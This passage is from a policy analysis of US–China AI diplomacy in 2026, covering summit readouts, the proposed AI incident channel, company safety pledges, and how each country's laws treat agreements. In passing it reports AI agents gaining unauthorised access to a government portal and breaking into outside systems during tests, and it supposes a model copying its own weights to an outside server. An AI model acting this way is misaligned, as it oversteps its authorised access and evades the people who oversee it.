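His account is still plausible, because a government may hesitate to declare a policy it already follows. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long resisted nuclear talks with it. In July 2024 it suspended arms control consultations with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing may have seen a sentence about nuclear weapons in both presidents' names as a first step into negotiations it did not want. If so, the two governments probably spent much of the year discussing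 whether to make any joint statement, and less of it discussing AI.

Parallel declarations were therefore not quick in this case. Officials still had to agree on the key sentence, much as they would have for a communiqué, though not on the text around it.

### An agreement missing from the American fact sheet

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, describes the two years after Geneva as a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. The freeze was due to end with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Before the trip, China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in touch about arrangements. Fudan University took this as a sign that diplomats were working on AI.

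The White House issued its main account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May. It lists an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, new boards for trade and investment, and shared positions on Iran and North Korea. It does not mention AI, although Bessent had called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the meeting.

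On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in reply to a question about AI that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that this confirmed what Bessent had already said.

The White House probably left AI out of the fact sheet because the document was addressed to American workers, farmers and industry, and talks with China about AI risk offered them nothing to buy or sell. Such talks also fitted badly with Trump's view that the main goal in AI is to beat China. The dialogue still went ahead, so the omission did not amount to a denial of it.

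Xi had proposed a new description of relations, "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". *Trump meets Xi; The new vision of building a constructive China-U.S. relationship*, in the newsletter Sinocism, pointed out that the first, much shorter White House readout that week also omitted this phrase. By 17 May the phrase was in the fact sheet, followed by "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese version in September had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and in November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". The two governments now share most of the wording but still differ on some of the terms.

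The May agreement on AI consisted of a minister's remarks and a spokesman's answer. Stan (2026) rightly emphasised in September that nobody had signed anything, but the headline, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was too harsh, because officials were about to hold the talks that the presidents had agreed on.

### One draft, two versions

The first talks took place in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. China's commerce ministry said they were part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Treasury and the commerce ministry were in charge, whereas diplomats and White House security staff had led the earlier discussion at Geneva. This change gave AI a regular place on the calendar but also tied the AI talks to the trade truce, so they might end if the truce collapsed.

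Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. Xi urged that AI remain under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote the next day in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line.

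A few hours later, at 11.29 p.m. in Washington, the White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) about six hours after that, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) the same evening in Beijing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages on AI one after the other.

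| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" |
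| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Both versions contain the phrase "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to", which two press offices are unlikely to have written independently. Officials must have agreed on a draft, or one side must have worked from the other's. At least part of the wording probably existed before the meeting, because Xi had used almost the same phrase when he spoke to Trump on the Thursday. Both versions also contain "next exchange", which makes sense only to a reader who knows about the talks held a few days earlier.

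These are parallel declarations by the definitions used here, even though the governments negotiated them much like a joint text. Each government controlled its own version, so the White House could publish late on a Friday night, and China could put AI seventh in a list of eight items, after cooperation against drugs and before the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

Some of these small differences matter more than others. "Established" describes something that already exists, while "agree on the establishment" allows for work still to be done. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, and "by November" could even mean before the month began. Such discrepancies would be a problem in a contract, but they caused no trouble here because both governments could accept any date in the autumn.

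The difference between "SI" and "AI" is more revealing, because China did not adopt the American term in its own text. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Perhaps Xi told Trump that he had no objection to the American term, and the White House reported this as agreement.

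Because the two governments published separately, they could proceed with their dialogue without first agreeing on a common term. The lack of one may cause problems later. If Congress redefines SI more narrowly, Beijing could classify an accident with a modest system as an "AI incident" while Washington considers it outside the channel's scope.

Both versions also fail to define an incident. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Had the portal been Chinese, American officials could not have learned from either text whether to call Beijing, how soon, or what to disclose about the model. Berkowitz made the same point about notifications the morning after the fact sheet appeared. Both versions omit the same things, so the gap does not come from publishing separately. The two governments had either agreed to leave these matters for later or run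 out of time.

They also had reasons to promise little. Weeks earlier, executives at several American AI companies had called for tighter regulation of the most advanced models. Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese state-backed media had described the warnings as fearmongering that would help the United States. When each government suspects that restraint is a trick by the other, they can accept little more than a dialogue and a telephone line, which don't limit what a company may build.

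The Chinese list ends with a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The list does not link this memorandum to the AI channel. An accident involving an AI-controlled weapon could therefore be handled through either channel, or officials on one side could assume that the other channel is handling it.

### What did Trump and Xi say in Shenzhen?

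Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. This time their governments' accounts of the meeting differed on AI.

Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on the need for guardrails but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he also mentioned a discussion of superintelligence, in which both men were keenly interested, without defining the term. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He still did not support international rules in general, since Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Agreeing to guardrails while rejecting global regulation is consistent if he meant a few understandings with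 Beijing and nothing that would bind American companies worldwide.

The fullest Chinese account is Yang and Wang's (2026) report for Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph of Xi's own remarks, after trade, drugs and telephone fraud. In a separate paragraph, Trump proposes more cooperation in farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence"). Xinhua's reporters thus translated Trump's term faithfully but kept the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks.

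Yang and Wang report what "the two sides" accepted only after these paragraphs. Both sides considered the meeting positive and constructive and agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports the same agreement in English. This part of the Chinese account does not include human control of AI.

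Chinese readouts usually distinguish what both presidents agreed to from what one urged on the other. Both texts from Lima in 2024 attributed the commitment on nuclear weapons to both presidents. In Shenzhen in 2026, Xi urged human control of AI on Trump, as he had in September. His sentence states a standing Chinese position and does not show what Trump accepted.

### Bessent's military agreement

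On 20 November, back in Washington, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a more specific point, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (as quoted by AsiaOne). He counted this among the trip's major achievements. Yang and Wang's account of the meeting does not mention military uses of AI.

Even as an American account, the claim is unclear, because Bessent described it in three ways. The first version covers "any" military decision. The second says SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The third says nobody should launch a major operation "without a human being involved". If a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles, the first version would require the crew to take part in each decision to fire. The other two would not, unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action.

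"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who approves an attack in the morning is involved in it, even if software then picks the targets all day. The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower but firmer, because it specified one decision and who must control it.

A speech Bessent gave to the National Committee on US-China Relations ten days earlier may help explain where the claim came from. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as also hoping to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". So the American side was already interested in human judgment when it arrived in Shenzhen, and Xi came with his line about human control. The public evidence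 fits two explanations. The presidents may simply have agreed in general terms, after which Bessent described the result as a military rule. Or they may have reached a military understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish.

He was also an unusual official to deliver this message, because the Treasury runs the trade consultations, and through them the AI dialogue, but commands no weapons. A matching remark from the Pentagon would have been stronger evidence of how American forces meant to behave.

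### What can one side's claim commit the other to?

A government can legally bind itself through public statements. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done so by stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound, and France had made the statements about its own conduct. A government cannot create such an obligation for another by describing what the other said in private. It is doubtful that Bessent's interview would bind even the United States, because he was summarising a conversation and did not promise any particular conduct.

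The claim still has a political effect, because Beijing has to choose whether to confirm, deny or ignore it. In May 2026, Guo confirmed the dialogue within days. In September, the Chinese government kept using its own term for AI but did not publicly dispute what the White House had said about it. China seems to have said nothing so far about the military claim. Silence carries little risk for Beijing, since it can endorse the idea later if that becomes useful, or say that Bessent misunderstood.

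This silence is neither consent nor rejection. Chinese officials do not correct every American account of a meeting, and publicly denying this one the day after a friendly summit would have been awkward even if it was wrong. The White House also omitted AI in May, which shows that an omission is not necessarily a rejection.

The claim may be more useful to China than to the United States. Suppose each country later deploys a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after an officer launches it. If Washington complained about the Chinese swarm, Beijing could answer that it had never published such a commitment and that an officer had been involved anyway. Beijing could support its own complaint about the American swarm by quoting a member of Trump's cabinet. The American government could still point to the officer, but it could not easily deny that the commitment existed.

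The claim could also help the officials conducting the dialogue. An American official can open the next round by asking whether China shares Bessent's description, and a Chinese official who wants an agreement can tell colleagues that the presidents have already discussed it. A sentence in both readouts would be a much better starting point, because officials would then argue about what "involved" means without first having to establish whether anyone had agreed to it.

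### Chip controls and the missing November round

Washington added new pressure during the Shenzhen talks by curbing remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said on CNBC that Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that few Chinese buyers were ordering it because they were trying to build their own supply. According to Stan, even the chips Washington had already licensed were not reaching China in September.

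Bessent insisted that this rivalry would not affect the military understanding. He also argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The first claim is reasonable, because both armed forces would want a human to approve the start of a war even if they had unequal access to chips. It is less convincing for cooperation on testing, where engineers would have to reveal something about their models to a government that is trying to hold their industry back or overtake it.

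Beijing did not make the connection publicly in Shenzhen either. At Geneva, its delegation had used the AI talks to complain about American restrictions. Yang and Wang's report does not mention chips. On trade, it says only that the two sides should address each other's concerns. China may have decided to keep AI safety apart from the chip dispute, or it may worry less about the controls now that its companies have some chips of their own.

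The round of talks promised for November is the easiest part of the September texts to check. On 17 November it was still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 5 December, there seems to have been no announcement that the round had taken place. If it did not, the two governments missed the date under both wordings, "by November" and "in November".

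They would have some room to argue otherwise. The September texts promise an "exchange", not a meeting of named officials, and Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Either government could present the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it, as they had in September, when China's commerce ministry disclosed the first talks only afterwards. Neither text requires a report, so outsiders can't tell whether a meeting took place unless one is announced.

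Neither government is likely to accuse the other over the date, since both made the promise and would share the blame. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce still unsettled. In Shenzhen they agreed to write an action plan for the whole relationship, but the Chinese account does not specify whether the plan will cover AI.

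## Do their separate AI pledges and rules match?

Most of the promises and rules that apply to AI developers in the United States and China were written without the other government's involvement. Some are still strikingly similar, and how long they stay that way depends partly on why they are similar. If officials coordinated two texts, a quarrel between the governments could end both. If one side imitated the other, it probably saw some use in the idea. If the two governments arrived at the same rule separately, each will keep it as long as its own reasons hold.

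### Two sets of military principles

In February 2023, the Netherlands hosted the first international conference on the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China were among the more than 60 governments that backed its "call to action", a modest, legally non-binding text, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. At the conference, the United States also proposed its own framework, and China recommended working through the UN.

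The American framework was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, armed forces should follow international law, use AI only within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and try to minimize accidents and unintended bias. Each government endorses it on its own authority. By November 2023, 47 states had done so, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia had not, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*.

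China had already set out its position in a paper for UN weapons talks in December 2021. It wanted weapons to stay under human control, and it called on major countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and not to seek absolute military advantage. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which also covers civilian AI and gives the UN a central role. The initiative includes the line that AI should always remain under human control, which Xi repeated in Shenzhen.

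DailyAI suggests that China stayed out of the declaration more because of who wrote it than because of what it said. This is a guess, but it fits China's decisions to sign the Dutch call to action and, in November 2023, the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Lim (2026) takes a similar view of Beijing's motives in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, arguing mainly that China wants an equal role in setting AI standards. American objections to the Chinese texts have more to do with their content. No recent administration would promise to stop seeking a military advantage, and the present one opposes new international structures for AI.

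The two sets of principles overlap mostly because both governments were restating ideas from the laws of war that they already accepted. China cannot have copied the American declaration, because the Chinese paper came out 14 months earlier. However, both governments' readouts from the 2024 Biden–Xi meeting in Lima included the line about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". American negotiators had evidently accepted this Chinese wording but left out the part about military advantage.

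The declaration has no enforcement procedure, so its effect now depends on whether the United States still supports it. The signs are mixed. At the 2024 conference in Seoul, the second in a series begun by the Netherlands, the United States endorsed a further document, but China did not. Neither country signed at the third conference, in Spain in February 2026. In June President Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets it as more cautious than his earlier policy, although the memorandum also aims to speed up adoption.

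### Company pledges from Seoul and China

Two sets of promises by companies match much more closely. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but only one Chinese company, Zhipu. In December, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

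| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for safety | Name a responsible leader and set up safety teams |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training; look for severe and new threats | Test before each release or update; for large models, put general reasoning and uses such as health care, finance and law first |
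| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure; adopt safety measures for open-source projects |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; give governments details too sensitive to publish | Disclose safety measures and the model's capabilities and limitations |

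The rows on responsibility and transparency match fairly well. Companies in both sets also promise red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The pledges differ in the row on limits. Suppose a company's testers find that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its engineers cannot prevent this. A Seoul signatory has promised not to release the model. A Chinese signatory has promised to test it and to inform the public of potential risks, but could then release it without clearly breaking its pledge.

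The difference in security comes partly from business models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company that plans to publish its weights has less reason to guard them than one that sells access to a closed model, but it still has customers' data to protect.

Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledges. Some of the language is identical, and the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer also sees a pattern of Beijing starting its own version of an idea before accepting the foreign one, as when it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. The lack of red lines in the Chinese pledges is also consistent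 with selective copying. According to Singer, Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

The Chinese pledges may still matter more in China than their weaker wording suggests. The alliance that organised them works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Its working groups drew up an earlier industry pledge and recommendations that became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies might therefore treat a voluntary pledge as a sign that a law will follow.

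Neither group has a good record of compliance. Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that have done so. The big American companies have since expanded their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek was absent from the Chinese pledges when they were reissued in July 2025 with slightly more about frontier risks.

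Chinese companies have done more since then. In autumn 2026 the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of the Kimi model for cyberattacks. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, was not among the original 17 signatories, so pledges alone do not explain the change. Moonshot's models had also become more dangerous in the meantime, and a company that accidentally sells the public a hacking tool gets into trouble with its own government first.

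### The rules at the end of 2026

Four days after Xi left Washington in September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

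Under deadlines added later, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to hold a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone outside it having assessed a model.

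The federal government also tests models before release, by agreement with the main developers. The executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early access, which is also voluntary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials completed the testing framework in August but did not publish it. Chinese regulators who wanted to adopt equivalent tests would therefore not know what the American ones involve.

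American companies can ignore the accord without penalty, but the US government has a much stronger tool in export controls. In June it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". An American company can therefore lose the right to sell a model overnight.

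Binding safety law comes from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million (Mills 2026, in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which makes the central Seoul promise binding, and to report critical incidents such as the theft of a model's weights. New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. These laws may not last. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Wilson Center, *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*). OpenAI has proposed writing the state rules into federal law and then barring states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

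China took the opposite route and began with registration. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, traces its system of filing, assessment and technical standards to rules from 2022. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must assess the chatbot's security and file it with the authorities. Under a 2024 standard, the company tests the model on at least 2,000 questions, including some on politically forbidden subjects. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, punishes violations. Mills reports that in 2026 it sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated material properly.

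China relies mostly on guidance to address catastrophic AI risks. Its main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 updates each year. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The third version, from September 2026, also covers AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration has used these frameworks to keep its influence without rushing to issue new binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

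On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency said it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin, a Chinese news magazine, noted that the country still has no national law devoted to AI. The agency also plans safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but the reports of the announcement summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) give no timetable.

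| Rule | Who follows it | Main subject | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | Up to $1 million |
| US export controls on models | Any developer the government names | Foreign access to dangerous capabilities | Loss of the right to offer the model |
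| Chinese filing and content review | Providers of public AI services | Mostly the content that models produce | No launch, or sanctions afterwards |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Chinese developers, as guidance | Safety risks, including agents and open models | None of its own |

The two countries show little sign of coordinating with or imitating each other. China's registration system is older than every AI-specific American rule in the table, and Washington has not copied it. The recent measures on both sides are better explained as reactions to the same events. The American order in June followed the discovery of what Mythos could do to software, and the accord followed several cases in which American models broke into outside systems during tests. At the November briefing, the Chinese official Wang Ruomeng also cited the year's AI security incidents, Sina reported.

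Some of the similarity comes from rivalry. MacCarthy points out that American officials restricted models partly because they suspected that Chinese users could turn them against American infrastructure, and that Chinese leaders have the same fear in reverse. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, while American agencies ban Chinese models from government systems. In July MacCarthy also expected Beijing to require its most capable models to be closed. That has not happened in every case; Concordia AI's October issue described China's new AI export controls as "not the end of open weight".

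### Is there a quiet convergence?

Singer thought that a consensus on safeguards had "quietly emerged" among leading developers in the two countries. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a broader claim about governments. It finds that the two governments agree on which risks are worst, how much computing makes a model "frontier", testing before release and reporting incidents.

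There is good evidence that the two countries recognize some of the same risks, since official documents in both mention cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They rank these risks differently, or did until recently. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged the same danger. This real shift owes more to what models have done than to diplomacy.

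The usual reference point for training compute is 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 uses it as a legal threshold, and GCSP reports that TC260's framework, which is guidance, has a special tier near the same figure. The article proposes a band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. If Washington chose the bottom of that band and Beijing the top, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would get special scrutiny in the United States but not in China.

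The claim is weakest on testing. Both countries examine models before release, but Chinese content reviewers check whether a model will produce banned political material, while American security testers check whether it can break into a power company. A model could pass either examination and fail the other. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a Chinese government-backed benchmark announced in July gives priority to data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These priorities are closer to consumer protection than to the American tests for weapons and hacking. MacCarthy thinks the Chinese review system could easily be adapted to safety, which is plausible because the hard part of building it was establishing the legal power to stop a release.

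Incident reports would be more useful to the other country, but developers send them only to their own authorities. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, a developer in San Francisco would notify California, and one in Beijing would notify Chinese authorities. Neither country's rules require the regulator to share the report with the other side, and the incident channel promised in September has no published threshold for use. Wang Ruomeng called in November for countries to coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response. That would close this gap, but Wang proposed doing so through multilateral bodies, which Washington distrusts.

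The US and China share concerns about AI and, to some extent, general tools for addressing them, but they agree much less on what a company must do and who can punish it for failing to do so.

### The case for matching without conditions

No rule or pledge discussed here lapses if the other country drops its own. The closest thing to a link is a clause in the Seoul commitments under which companies' risk thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments have joined. A US–China agreement could therefore change what American signatories and Zhipu have promised, but none exists yet.

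Because the rules are unconditional, neither government can use its own restraint to obtain the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has developed the argument that unconditional rules are more stable into a case for safety in parallel. A government that tests models to protect its own power grid has no reason to stop because its rival has stopped. It doesn't need to inspect the rival's laboratories, and a false accusation of cheating cannot bring the arrangement down. China's climate target survived two American withdrawals from the Paris agreement for much the same reason.

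The argument holds for some measures and fails for others, depending on who gets the benefit. Suppose a country that spends a month on testing loses 2 points because its rival gains ground, but saves 3 points by avoiding accidents at home. It gains by testing whatever the rival does. Now suppose a year's delay would lose it 10 points in the same way and save it 6. The country would be worse off delaying alone, but if the rival delayed as well, neither would lose ground and each would be 6 points better off. A government in that position would want to make its delay conditional on its rival's.

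Unconditional rules can also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with the rival. Klare recounts that soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced models. China had done nothing to provoke this and had no standing to object. The same could happen to SB 53 if the Justice Department wins in court, or to a Chinese standard if Beijing decided it was slowing growth.

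Most of the measures the two countries have matched so far resemble the month of testing. Safety teams, audits and incident reports are a fairly small burden on developers and protect the country that requires them. Neither government has adopted anything like the year's delay. Lee (2026) observes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed in September to slow anything down, and Trump said after the summit that he still intended to outpace China.

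## What does a formal agreement cost each government at home?

Delaying AI development by a year would hurt a country if its rival did not do the same, so a government considering a delay would want its promise to depend on the other side's. Governments usually put such promises in a joint text, which each side's own institutions must then approve.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political texts

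Under American law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Even so, 13 of the 15 major arms control agreements since 1945 that *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists as including both Washington and Moscow won approval. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the second SALT treaty in 1980. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only 7% of Republicans in favour.

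Like a treaty, an executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but the president can conclude it without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the authority has to come from an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. The State Department has relied on Article II alone for agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. An agreement with China to exchange secret findings about dangerous models might rest on it too. If an agreement required American companies to delay a model, Congress would probably have to pass a law to make them comply, unless the president could interpret export-control law broadly enough to require the delay.

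A political text has no legal force, and for a long time the president had no general duty to show one to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to submit executive agreements but not political texts. Congress closed much of this gap in 2022, and the State Department began applying the new rules in autumn 2023. Each month, it must now send Congress all "qualifying" non-binding instruments, and it must publish most of them within about four months.

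A text qualifies if it involves a foreign government and is likely to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the administration's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department submitted the text with its May report. The opposition can therefore force the disclosure of a political text without winning a vote.

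A non-binding joint text with China on AI would almost certainly qualify, because one of the State Department's criteria is whether a text matters to relations with another country. The department has already reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. Parallel declarations are harder to classify. If officials negotiated the wording, as they apparently did in September 2026, Congress could argue that the law covers the declarations. A pledge that Washington wrote alone would probably fall outside the law.

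The law does not cover non-binding texts that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies make under their own authority, so it might never require officials to send Congress the crisis-communication memorandum that the two militaries promised in September. It also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but has no such explicit rule for non-binding ones. If Trump and Xi did agree at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Bessent said the next day, Congress may have no right to a written version.

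Even the texts the law covers sometimes arrive late. In June 2026 Congress's auditors recommended that the State Department make its reports more timely and complete. The publisher of the legal website Lawfare has sued over late and missing texts, and in August a judge let most of the case go ahead.

Congress can also demand a say over a particular deal. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes "report-and-wait" laws, which require the president to submit a text to Congress and wait before it takes effect. Some of these laws let the text take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, while others require Congress to approve it first. In 2015 Congress gave itself the chance to reject President Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, which was a political commitment rather than a treaty. Opponents needed 60 Senate votes to bring their resolution to a final vote and got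 58. The support of 42 senators was therefore enough to save the deal, whereas a treaty would have needed up to 67.

### How China approves a text

Under China's constitution, the State Council, which is the cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify the important ones. A 1990 law lists these, including political treaties such as peace treaties, treaties on borders and extradition, and any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law. For lesser agreements, the State Council's approval is enough, or the ministry concerned files the text with the council.

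An AI treaty that changed what Chinese developers must do would probably need ratification. A communiqué or a parallel declaration would not.

| Form | Approval in the United States | What Congress receives | Approval in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | The text, before it votes | Standing Committee, for the listed kinds |
| Executive agreement | The president, if existing law gives the authority | The text, in a monthly report | State Council, or a ministry that files the text |
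| Non-binding joint text | The president | The text, if it is important and outside the exceptions | No ratification |
| Unilateral declaration | The president | Usually nothing | No ratification |

The Communist Party's leaders settle the outcome before the Standing Committee meets, so a Chinese leader does not have to secure votes for a treaty as an American president does. Ratification can still take a long time if the leaders are in no hurry. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it, and many observers think Beijing has been waiting for Washington to ratify first. China and the United States had both announced a halt to their own tests before the treaty opened for signature, which each government found easier than accepting a permanent obligation not to test.

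### When does a declaration bind the government that makes it?

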